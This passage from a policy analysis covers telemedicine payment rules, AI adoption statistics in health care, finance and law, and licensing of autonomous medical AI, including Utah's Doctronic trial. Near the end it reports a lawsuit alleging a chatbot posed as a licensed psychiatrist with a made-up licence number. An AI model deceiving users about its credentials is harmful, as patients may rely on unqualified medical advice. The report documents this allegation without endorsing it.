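We also can't tell which payment rule mattered most. *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* recounts that in 2020 Medicare dropped its geographic limits, raised its rates for remote visits to match in-person rates, and stopped requiring patients to pay part of the bill. *From Expansion to Expiration*, a 2026 review of 19 studies, concludes that ending the geographic limits helped most, but its evidence is largely qualitative.

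Medicare's rules cannot be the whole explanation either. They did not apply to the privately insured patients in the study by Koumpias and colleagues, yet telehealth made up only about 0.2% of those patients' mental-health visits in 2019. Their insurers may have paid little for it. But clinics also had to choose software and rearrange their schedules, and doctors and patients had to get used to talking by video. In 2020 they had to do all this within weeks.

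After the fear of infection faded, telehealth use in Medicare settled at about half its 2020 level. If Medicare had changed its payment rules in 2015 instead, adoption might have been much slower, because few clinics would have had such an urgent reason to make these complementary investments. Still, Congress had created the payment obstacle and could have removed it without changing anyone's licence.

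### Firms that never formed

The 5% figure leaves out businesses that never started because of licensing. If 20 specialists in a rare disease wanted to see patients by video in all 50 states, they would need 1,000 licences in total and would have to keep renewing them, so they might reasonably decide not to try. The patients they would have seen would also be missing from the 2021 data, since few people would build a national clinic on an emergency waiver that might end in a few months.

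Some national companies formed under the old rules. Teladoc, founded in 2002, built a network of doctors licensed in the states where its customers lived. Licensing raised the cost of such a service, and we don't know how many smaller or more specialised firms that cost kept out.

A 2026 study, *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location*, gives some reason to doubt that the hidden effect was enormous. Among the specialists who used telemedicine most, the share of visits with patients living at least 20 miles away rose from 13.1% in December 2018 to 18.2% in December 2023. Among those who used it least, the share rose from 19.6% to 20.9%. Even the heaviest users still mostly treated patients who lived within 20 miles. But many states had restored their licence rules by 2023, and an established psychiatrist with a full list of local patients has little reason to look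 for more in distant states, whereas a company designed for a national market might have behaved very differently.

### Temporary rules

Congress has repeatedly extended most of Medicare's pandemic payment rules for telehealth without making them permanent. Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues list the extensions up to March 2025. K&L Gates' *Climbing Back Up the Telehealth Cliff* (2025) and the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027* cover the later ones.

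| Congress acted in | Rules extended to |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 31 December 2024 |
| December 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
| March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| November 2025, after a 43-day lapse | 30 January 2026 |
| February 2026, after a lapse of a few days | 31 December 2027 |

During the autumn lapse, some patients received letters warning that they might have to pay the full cost of a video visit, according to the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *With telehealth coverage on the brink* (2026). Other letters told patients that the clinic was cancelling the appointment or moving it to the office. Congress later paid for the visits that had gone ahead, but this didn't help patients whose clinics had cancelled.

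In *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers*, Kyles (2026) suggests that the shutdown and the uncertainty around it may explain why the share of Part B patients using telehealth fell to 23% in 2025. The lapse alone probably can't explain the drop, because a patient needed only one telehealth visit in the other ten and a half months to count as a user.

Remote prescribing of controlled drugs also depended on temporary exemptions after 2020. The requirement for an in-person examination comes from the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, which Congress named after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose. He had got the painkiller Vicodin from an online pharmacy, on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. The Act allowed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to exempt doctors through a special registration, but the agency did not finalise one until December 2026, in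 *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026).

That rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day the temporary exemptions would otherwise have ended. A Las Vegas psychiatrist says in *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) that a rural patient might have faced a six-hour drive to continue treatment. The new route is permanent, but doctors will generally need an additional DEA registration for each state where they treat patients this way.

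Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues argue that Medicare's short extensions forced clinics to plan staffing and technology around the possibility that payment would stop. They did not measure how much investment this prevented. Medicare pays for each visit, so a clinic recovers the cost of equipment only while payment continues. The HITECH subsidy, by contrast, helped providers pay for the record system itself.

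The deadline for renewing telemedicine payment rules matters more to a clinic when the system it is considering costs more. After the extension of February 2026, a clinic could count on about 23 months of payment. Suppose a telemedicine system would earn it $40,000 a year for five years. The clinic would earn $200,000 if Congress keeps renewing the rules, but only about $77,000 if they expire at the end of 2027. Ignoring interest, a $100,000 system is worth buying if the chance of renewal is above 19%, and Congress's record suggests that it is. For a $180,000 system, the chance would have to be above 84%.

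Temporary rules therefore probably do little to stop a clinic from buying cameras and software, but they are more likely to deter it from redesigning its offices or training a team to work only by video, because those investments take longer to pay off. Medicare's extension of November 2025 lasted eleven weeks. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 similarly discouraged long-term investment by electricity companies as their 21-year deadline approached.

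## How far AI has spread in regulated sectors, 2016 to 2026

Unlike telemedicine, which changed where doctors treated patients, AI might do part of the doctor's work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

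Ten years later, American hospitals are still hiring radiologists. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year and that radiologists earned 48% more than in 2015. The *New York Times* reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

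A shortage of approved products does not explain the limited use of AI in medicine. By mid-2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in America, had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. But authorisation is a poor measure of use. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for the billing codes that cover AI devices. The FDA had authorised more than 500 devices by then, but only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease.

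Those claims understate use, because many AI devices have no billing code of their own. A hospital could run such a device on every chest X-ray without its use appearing in the data. The missing code also gives hospitals a reason not to buy the device, since they would have to pay for it out of their ordinary fee for the scan.

Hiring data also suggested that health care was behind. In *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found that job advertisements in health care listed AI skills less often than those in most other industries. They suggested that the causes were the limits of the algorithms, poor access to data, regulation and misaligned incentives. Job advertisements were a reasonable measure of adoption when organisations had to hire people to build AI. But they do not capture clinics that buy finished software or doctors who use chatbots,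 and such uses probably account for most of the growth since 2022.

### Health care, finance, law and transport

The Census Bureau began asking American businesses about AI in September 2023. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7% had then used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that the share rose to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau started asking about AI use in any business function, and the reported share jumped to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so the two series aren't comparable.

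The table combines figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) with later ones from CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors*. The April health care figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the same survey.

| Sector | Used AI in the two weeks to 19 April 2026 | Later in 2026 |
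|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 43.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | – | 37.6% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 36.0% |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% | 24.7% |
| Retail trade | about 14% | – |
| All firms | 19.8% | – |

The 37.6% figure for professional services is only a rough guide to law firms, because the category also includes accountants, engineers and advertising agencies. Transport is near the bottom for AI adoption. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* groups it with agriculture and construction as sectors where, nationally, physical work dominates and adoption lags.

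Heavily regulated sectors are therefore at both ends of the ranking, and lightly regulated retail is below the average. The amount of desk work in a sector predicts its use of AI much better than the amount of regulation. As with computers, this may be because the law rarely reserves desk work for licence holders, so this pattern doesn't show that regulation has no effect.

Health care businesses are only slightly more likely than the average firm to use AI. In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used it, against 24.6% of all firms. The difference in a single survey is unreliable, since the health care figure had been 24.8% two weeks earlier. The sector's lead averaged 1.8 percentage points over twelve weeks, down from 2.9 the previous winter. Within the sector, nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors'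 offices and other outpatient care, although both are heavily regulated.

The Bureau changed its question again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note explaining that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the first survey with the new wording, the health care figure fell to 24.6% and the figure for all firms to 24.2%. The fall in health care is probably mostly chance, because the earlier figure of 27.6% was unusually high. Each business answers once every twelve weeks, so the fairest comparison is with the survey twelve weeks earlier, which should have gone to the same group. In that survey, the health care figure was 23.5% and the figure for all firms was 21.8%, so use was still rising.

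The twelve-week averages allow a rough estimate of how fast adoption is growing. Over about eight months, use rose from 17.9% to 23.3% among all firms and from 20.7% to 25.0% in health care. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, this implies a slope b of about 0.48 for all firms and 0.36 for health care. At those rates, adoption would take about 9 years to rise from 10% to 90% among all firms and about 12 years in health care. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that the share of businesses with at least ten employees using AI rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026, which implies a similar b of about 0.5.

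Eight months of noisy data can't establish that health care is adopting AI more slowly. Even the lower slope is more than twice the roughly 0.15 for electric motors in factories and computers in homes. But factory electrification was measured by motor capacity, while the Census counts any business that used AI at all.

### Why the figures range from 11% to 78%

Much of the disagreement about AI adoption arises because surveys count different things. The Census survey, for example, counts any use in the past two weeks, however slight.

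The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several surveys from late 2025. About 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, while 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some kind of AI. The Federal Reserve attributes the gap mainly to differences in who was surveyed and whether the survey counted people or firms. For example, if a bank with 50,000 employees uses AI only in its marketing department, all 50,000 can still count as working at a firm that has adopted AI.

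*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

Payment records also give a high figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses had paid for AI by September 2026. The data seem to come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are probably keener on new software than the average business.

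At the other extreme, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for deep integration. They had a language model read the passages on AI in large companies' annual reports and score each company from 1 to 5. In 2025, 11% scored 5, meaning AI was a core part of their strategy and embedded across their operations. Technology companies made up two-thirds of that group. The method depends on how companies describe themselves to investors, so it may underrate AI use at regulated firms in particular. An insurer could use AI to sort every claim and still score low if its report described this as routine administration.

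| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 companies with AI deeply integrated, 2025 | 11% |
| American firms using AI in any function, two weeks to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| American individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| American businesses paying for AI, September 2026 | over 50% |
| Firms in four countries using AI, according to executives | 69% |
| American labour force at firms that have adopted AI, November 2025 | 78% |

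The best evidence on how deeply firms use AI comes from a supplement to the Census survey. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Adopters used it most in sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and IT, and least in production, distribution and purchasing. Among very large firms in finance and professional services, 50–60% used AI somewhere in the business, well above the rate for other firms. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the survey, and it is hard to know whether AI users were more likely to answer.

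Workers sometimes adopt AI before their employer does. In the same data, workers used generative AI at 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. Adoption also varies among people with similar jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in 80% of occupations at least one in five workers used generative AI, but in most of these occupations fewer than half did. The paper describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". If a rule were holding back a whole occupation, we might expect almost no one in it to use AI, so wide variation within an occupation suggests that skill, interest or the employer's policy also matters.

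AI use within firms can grow quickly even when the number of adopters doesn't. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations. The amount of text it produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that already had it in June 2025, the amount grew nearly fourfold, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers. OpenAI ran the study, and longer answers would raise this measure even if people asked for no more help. But even growth this large among existing users would not appear in the Census figures, which count a user the same way however much it uses AI.

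### Doctors, nurses and lawyers

Doctors have adopted AI faster than the figures for health care businesses suggest. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of doctors used AI (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*), up from 38% in 2023. In a November 2026 survey by Doximity, more than half of doctors used AI every day (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). They use it to search the medical literature and help with clinical decisions as well as paperwork, though many worry about its accuracy and its effect on trainees. Doximity runs an online network for doctors and offers AI tools, so its respondents may be more enthusiastic about AI than other doctors.

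Nurses use AI less, but their use is growing fast. The share using it daily doubled to 32%, and they use it mainly for patient education, communication and administration (Twenter, 2026, *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles*).

Health workers as a whole use AI at work less than other workers do. In a Census Bureau household survey from March 2026, about a third of health workers had used AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41% of other workers (EconoTimes, *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers*, 2026). The gap was 12.2 percentage points after adjustment for age, education, income and type of employment.

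Health care businesses can be slightly ahead of other firms in AI use while health workers are behind other workers, because the two surveys use different weights. The business survey gives a two-doctor practice the same weight as a large hospital, whereas the household survey counts every worker once. Most health workers are not doctors, and many are nurses and aides who spend the day washing, lifting and monitoring patients. Education and income only partly capture this difference in tasks, so the 12-point gap is not a good estimate of the effect of regulation.

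In the household survey, only 17.4% of health workers used AI for administrative tasks, compared with 29.9% of other workers. This fits particularly badly with regulation as the main cause of low adoption, because licensing law restricts administration less than any other part of health care. Health workers used AI more than other workers for only one activity, "medical care". The questionnaire didn't define that term, and only 10.4% of the people contacted responded, so neither result is strong evidence.

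Patients can provide only limited evidence of how widely clinics use AI. Nearly half of American adults do not know whether anyone has used AI in their care, according to a Pew Research Center survey described in *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026).

Lawyers started using AI later than doctors, but their use grew quickly. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Those figures are old for such a fast-changing technology, and the 37.6% for professional services in 2026 is a share of firms, not lawyers. Chatterji and colleagues found that legal and regulatory work was also a common use of ChatGPT Enterprise, though much of that work probably takes place in companies other than law firms.

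### Which tasks have changed hands

Nearly all of this professional use is assistive AI, meaning a licensed professional reviews the output before it takes effect. For example, a doctor reads and signs the note that a program drafted from a recording of the visit, and a lawyer reads the contract clauses that a program found. Both professionals are still responsible for any mistakes they miss.

Autonomous AI, whose output takes effect without a professional reviewing that case, is still rare in medicine and law. Software does not routinely diagnose patients, prescribe drugs or represent clients in court on its own. One exception is diabetic eye disease, which FDA-authorised programs can diagnose without a specialist reading the image. The law restricts much of the rest, but hospitals can also turn down tools that regulators allow. In October 2026, technology chiefs at several health systems,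 including Mass General Brigham in Boston, described AI uses that they still would not deploy (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy*). Changing the law would not necessarily lead hospitals to adopt those uses.

Census figures show the same preference for assistance across the economy. Among firms that use AI, 66% use it only to help with tasks that people still do, according to Bonney and colleagues. Of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a few. Most of these firms face no licensing law that would stop them going further. So some of the caution in medicine would probably exist even without licensing, perhaps because AI still makes mistakes or because managers haven't reorganised the work around it.

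Within medicine, billing and claims management have adopted AI fastest. The Peterson Health Technology Institute attributed this to the payment system in an October 2026 report, which Owens (2026) summarises in *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*. Most American insurers pay a fee for each service, so hospitals buy AI that helps them bill for more services or collect more for each one. Insurers buy AI to check those bills, and the resulting "bot wars" can raise costs without improving care.

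Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $100 for each of its 1,000 visits a month. A program that finds missed charges and adds 3% to the average bill brings in another $3,000 a month. A program that safely answers 100 patients' questions without a visit loses the clinic $10,000, unless it can fill those appointments with other patients. The clinic therefore has good reason to buy the first program, even though the second may be much better for patients.

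Paying a fee each time AI performs a service could raise spending enormously, because AI can repeat a service thousands of times at little extra cost. If the insurer instead pays the clinic a fixed amount per patient, the clinic keeps the savings from avoided visits. But the Peterson report argues that even this gives too little reward for the initial work of redesigning how the clinic operates. The need for similar redesign slowed the adoption of electric motors and electronic health records.

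Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, told Owens that administrative uses "are not regulated, and they can make money" for those who adopt them. Billing has both advantages, so its rapid adoption doesn't show which one matters more. Telemedicine provides some evidence that payment matters, because Medicare use fell when payment lapsed and licensing stayed the same. For autonomous AI, though, an insurer's payment would be useless if the law still required a doctor to do the work.

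The payment argument also fits assistive clinical AI less well than autonomous AI. Doctors use AI to search the medical literature even though no insurer pays them for it, probably because it saves them time and costs little. Note-taking software has a similar appeal, since a doctor who finishes her notes sooner can see another patient and bill for the visit. Health care spending on AI more than doubled in a year, and part of the money went to assistants for clinicians (Heath, 2026, *Health AI spend doubles as providers invest in clinical copilots, front-office AI*).

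### Medical and legal questions to chatbots

People can also ask a chatbot about a rash or an eviction notice without involving a doctor or lawyer, which bypasses the rules of those sectors. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people asked ChatGPT about health every day. In a typical week, about one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asked about health.

These worldwide figures come from a company with an interest in showing that its product is useful, and they include questions about exercise and insurance bills as well as symptoms. An independent KFF poll in 2024 found more modest use in America, where 17% of adults, and 25% of those under 30, used chatbots for health information at least once a month. Use has grown a lot since then, so the current share is probably higher.

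It is less clear how often a chatbot's answer replaces a visit to a doctor. Someone who asks about a sore throat may stay at home, or may book an appointment she would not otherwise have made. She would still need a prescriber to get an antibiotic. Good figures on legal questions are harder to find, and it is also unclear how often a chatbot replaces a lawyer. A tenant who gets help with a letter to her landlord might never have hired one.

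### The personal computer and the internet at the same age

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the spread of generative AI with that of earlier technologies, using national surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. About two years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, 39.4% used generative AI, according to an early account of the study (Delcid, Gao and Jeon, 2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put the share using generative AI at 54.6%.

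The comparison depends on the starting dates. The count for personal computers starts with the first mass-market model in 1981, though hobbyists had been buying them since the 1970s. If the count for AI started instead with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, AI would have taken four years to reach 39.4%. That is still faster than the personal computer, but by a smaller margin.

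AI's early lead over the personal computer came from use at home, as VentureBeat noted in its article on the study. At work, AI was spreading only about as fast as personal computers had in the 1980s, a finding that the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* repeats. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes AI adoption as faster than the personal computer's but does not separate use at home from use at work, which matters more for productivity.

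More recent figures suggest that AI has also spread faster at work than computers did. In late 2024, 27% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10% used it every workday. By 2026, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, according to the St. Louis Fed. AI reached that share in less than four years, while computer use at work passed 43% in about 1992, eleven years after the mass-market personal computer appeared, according to Census figures.

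AI was easier to start using than computers had been. An office that wanted computers in 1984 had to buy the machines and teach people to type on them. ChatGPT ran on computers and phones that people already had, and they could use it by writing ordinary sentences. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives both as reasons for AI's unusually fast spread. It also found signs that companies may need to spend heavily on organising their data before AI can handle complicated work. For example, a doctor can ask a chatbot about a drug without connecting it to patient records or deciding who is responsible for its mistakes, but a hospital that wants AI to manage its patients' care has to do both.

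## Licensing and liability rules for AI that acts alone, 2018 to 2026

A company that wants to sell autonomous medical AI in the United States needs FDA clearance, state law that lets software do the work, health insurers that agree to pay for it, and a malpractice insurer willing to cover its mistakes. Different bodies make these decisions, so a company can succeed with one and fail with another.

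### Clearance, practice law, payment and insurance

Software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device, so its maker has to show the FDA that it is safe and works. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that only advises professionals, if they can check the basis for the advice themselves. Autonomous AI cannot use this exemption, because no professional checks its advice. A program that is exempt as an adviser might therefore need a full FDA review if it acts alone.

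According to CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025. The paper also cites estimates that a start-up whose product needs clearance should expect to spend more than $500,000 on regulation and security. Since December 2024, a company has been able to describe future software changes in its original application and make them later without applying again. This removes part of the recurring delay for products that change often, but only for changes the company foresaw.

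FDA clearance lets a company sell a product but does not override state scope-of-practice law, so a cleared program that recognises eczema in a photograph still cannot prescribe a steroid cream to treat it.

Payment usually requires a billing code. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), Medicare's fee schedule had 26 codes for clinical AI in January 2026. Only three were permanent, and the others existed mainly to collect data on use. Malpractice insurers have to price coverage for autonomous AI with almost no claims history.

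Some products avoid the licensing problem by working under a doctor's instructions. In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for an AI that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses. It doesn't need approval for each change, as long as it stays within limits that the patient's own licensed clinician has set.

### The eye examination that Medicare pays for

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices anything. The company IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, built a program that looks for this damage. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the program either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

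IDx tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. It caught 87% of those who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not. If a clinic tested 1,000 patients, 200 of whom had more than mild disease, the program would refer about 174 of the 200 and miss 26. It would also refer about 72 of the other 800, so specialists would see about 246 people instead of 1,000.

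The FDA authorised the program in April 2018. State licensing law posed little obstacle, because a primary-care doctor orders the examination as she would a blood test, and the program doesn't prescribe or treat. The company carried malpractice insurance and accepted responsibility for wrong diagnoses.

Payment took longer. The examination got its own billing code in January 2021, and Medicare set a national rate for it in 2022, nearly four years after the FDA's decision. Medicare now pays for a diagnostic report that no physician has reviewed (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026, *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*).

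Even so, few patients had the examination. The search of 11 billion insurance claims described in the previous section found only 15,097 claims for this code by June 2023, or about 6,000 a year. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, and most of them should have their eyes checked regularly. The database doesn't cover everyone, but even if it missed nine out of ten examinations, the program would have reached fewer than one in 500 diabetics each year.

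By 2023 the law no longer kept most clinics from using the program, but a clinic still had to buy a camera, train someone to use it and fit the test into a short appointment, all for a modest fee. Use was still very low five years after clearance, though those figures are more than three years old and use has probably grown since.

### State limits on AI therapy

States have been strictest about psychotherapy. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 allowing only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administration and some supporting tasks, but not to make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients. Nevada also restricted AI in mental health care that year. Manatt Health reports that in 2026 Colorado and Maine adopted rules much like Illinois's, and that Colorado also barred insurers from paying for psychotherapy performed by AI.

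Other states permit more. The table compares four approaches, using Manatt Health's survey, JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules* for Texas, and Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) for Utah.

| State | Rule | Room for autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Colorado, Maine | Therapists may use AI only in a supporting role | None in therapy |
| Vermont | A professional must review and approve mental health services | None, outside approved research |
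| Texas | Practitioners must personally review AI output before a clinical decision | None in a practitioner's diagnosis or treatment |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must tell users that they are AI | Some, and the state can waive further rules for a trial |

Therapy is an obvious place for these restrictions because it consists mostly of conversation, which a chatbot can imitate.

The bans apply to services that companies offer as therapy, so people in Chicago can still discuss their panic attacks with a general-purpose chatbot, without a therapist reviewing its replies. Some states therefore regulate chatbots directly. Six of the eight chatbot laws that states passed in the first half of 2026 require operators to detect signs of a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts. We don't yet have good evidence on whether the therapy bans reduce the use of AI for emotional support or just shift it to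 products that aren't marketed as therapy.

States considered more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and governors signed only 29.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in the other direction. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, which temporarily waives certain rules for a company while the state monitors the results. In January 2026 the office began a 12-month trial with Doctronic, a start-up whose chatbot renews prescriptions.

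A patient confirms her identity on Doctronic's website and answers questions about her medicines and medical history. Doctronic's chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send a renewal to her pharmacy or refer her to one of the company's doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits renewals to 30, 60 or 90 days and excludes controlled drugs, new prescriptions and changes of treatment.

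The trial has three phases, and in Phase 1 a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. After about three months, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctors and the AI sometimes disagreed, but Doctronic rated the risk in those cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users.

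The clean record is weak evidence for autonomous use because a doctor had approved everything. A better measure is how often the AI would have made a serious mistake without that check. If it makes such a mistake in a fraction p of renewals, the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 250 reviews without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean reviews.

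Doctronic says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). This statistic, the company's best known, doesn't settle the question either, because the remaining 1% might consist of trivial differences or dangerous ones, and agreeing on a treatment plan is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking a drug.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, but gave no estimate of how often this would happen (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also complained that nobody had consulted them. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). It kept the trial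 going but, according to Manatt Health, promised to consult the board about future medical agreements.

Federal law is a larger uncertainty, because a state can waive only its own rules. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts think Doctronic's product needs FDA permission, and that the company's executives would not say whether they had asked for it. The executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, but a future commissioner could take a different view.

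In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing all of Doctronic's renewals, though the company expected to move to full automation soon. By then Utah had also made an agreement with a psychiatry company, and in October it approved three more trials. These cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The acne service, from Nolla Health, must pass through three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

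This kind of trial gives a company little security. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state end Doctronic's waiver at any time and for any reason. This uncertainty matters most for investments that take years to pay off, as with Medicare's temporary telehealth rules.

### The AI Clinical Services Act

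The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to replace such waivers with a permanent licence. Its model bill would create a new type of health-care provider, a company licensed to deliver care through AI. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither state passed one. The institute posted version 2.1 on 25 September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

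The procedure is quick. The Cicero Institute's August text, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), gives the state 30 days to say whether an application is complete and another 90 to decide. An ethics review can add 30 more. If the state misses its deadline, a company that swears it meets the requirements automatically receives a provisional licence, which lasts at most 90 days.

Successful applicants normally spend two years on a provisional licence. During that time the state can limit the number of patients, the places served and the conditions treated, and can require doctors to confirm a set number of decisions. To get a full licence, the company must show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. A fully autonomous service could then diagnose patients and prescribe anything except controlled drugs.

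The bill would also make it hard for a state to add restrictions later. A new rule that materially narrows what licensed AI may do would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so any four members could block it, even if all four clinicians on the board supported it. The governor could dismiss any member at will. Medical boards could not stop doctors from relying on licensed AI.

The bill would bar private insurers from refusing to cover a service only because AI delivered it. State programmes would normally pay for results or pay a fixed amount per patient, instead of paying a fee for each service. The state cannot commit Medicare's money, so payment for services to most older patients would still depend on the federal government.

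The bill's biggest weakness is that it may conflict with federal device law. Its main licence is for services that don't rely on FDA clearance, on the theory that they are medical practice and not products. But the bill expressly does not authorize violations of federal law, and no state can decide for the FDA what counts as a device. If the FDA disagreed with the theory, the licence might be of little use.

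The institute argues that people will use medical AI anyway, so patients are safer with licensed and insured services than with consumer apps. This argument is strong where the alternative is an unregulated chatbot or no care at all, but weaker where a patient already has a doctor. Azra Bihorac, the physician who writes Nonalgorithmic, objects that a medical licence binds a person whom a board can question, while the AI licence binds a company. She also notes that the bill's damages cap and two-thirds rule serve AI companies' economic interests, although the bill condemns rules that protect doctors' interests.

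### Unauthorised practice of law

American states also forbid people without a law licence to practise law, though they define legal practice differently. Anyone can usually publish general legal information, but often only a lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. A chatbot that reads a tenant's lease and tells her which defence to raise comes much closer to giving legal advice than a website that explains how eviction works.

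Legal software needs no equivalent of FDA clearance, so a company can launch a product before knowing whether a court will object. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. The insurer asked for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. The case is unusual because the user's opponent brought it, and it is not clear that licensing law is meant to protect opponents from bad legal help.

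Pennsylvania brought a similar case over medicine in May 2026. It sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot had allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and given a made-up licence number. Manatt Health points out that the state relied on its Medical Practice Act, which would let it obtain a court order without proving harm to any patient. The fake licence number makes this case easier to win than one against a chatbot that answers medical questions but clearly says it is not a doctor. A win for Pennsylvania might therefore not affect most medical chatbots.

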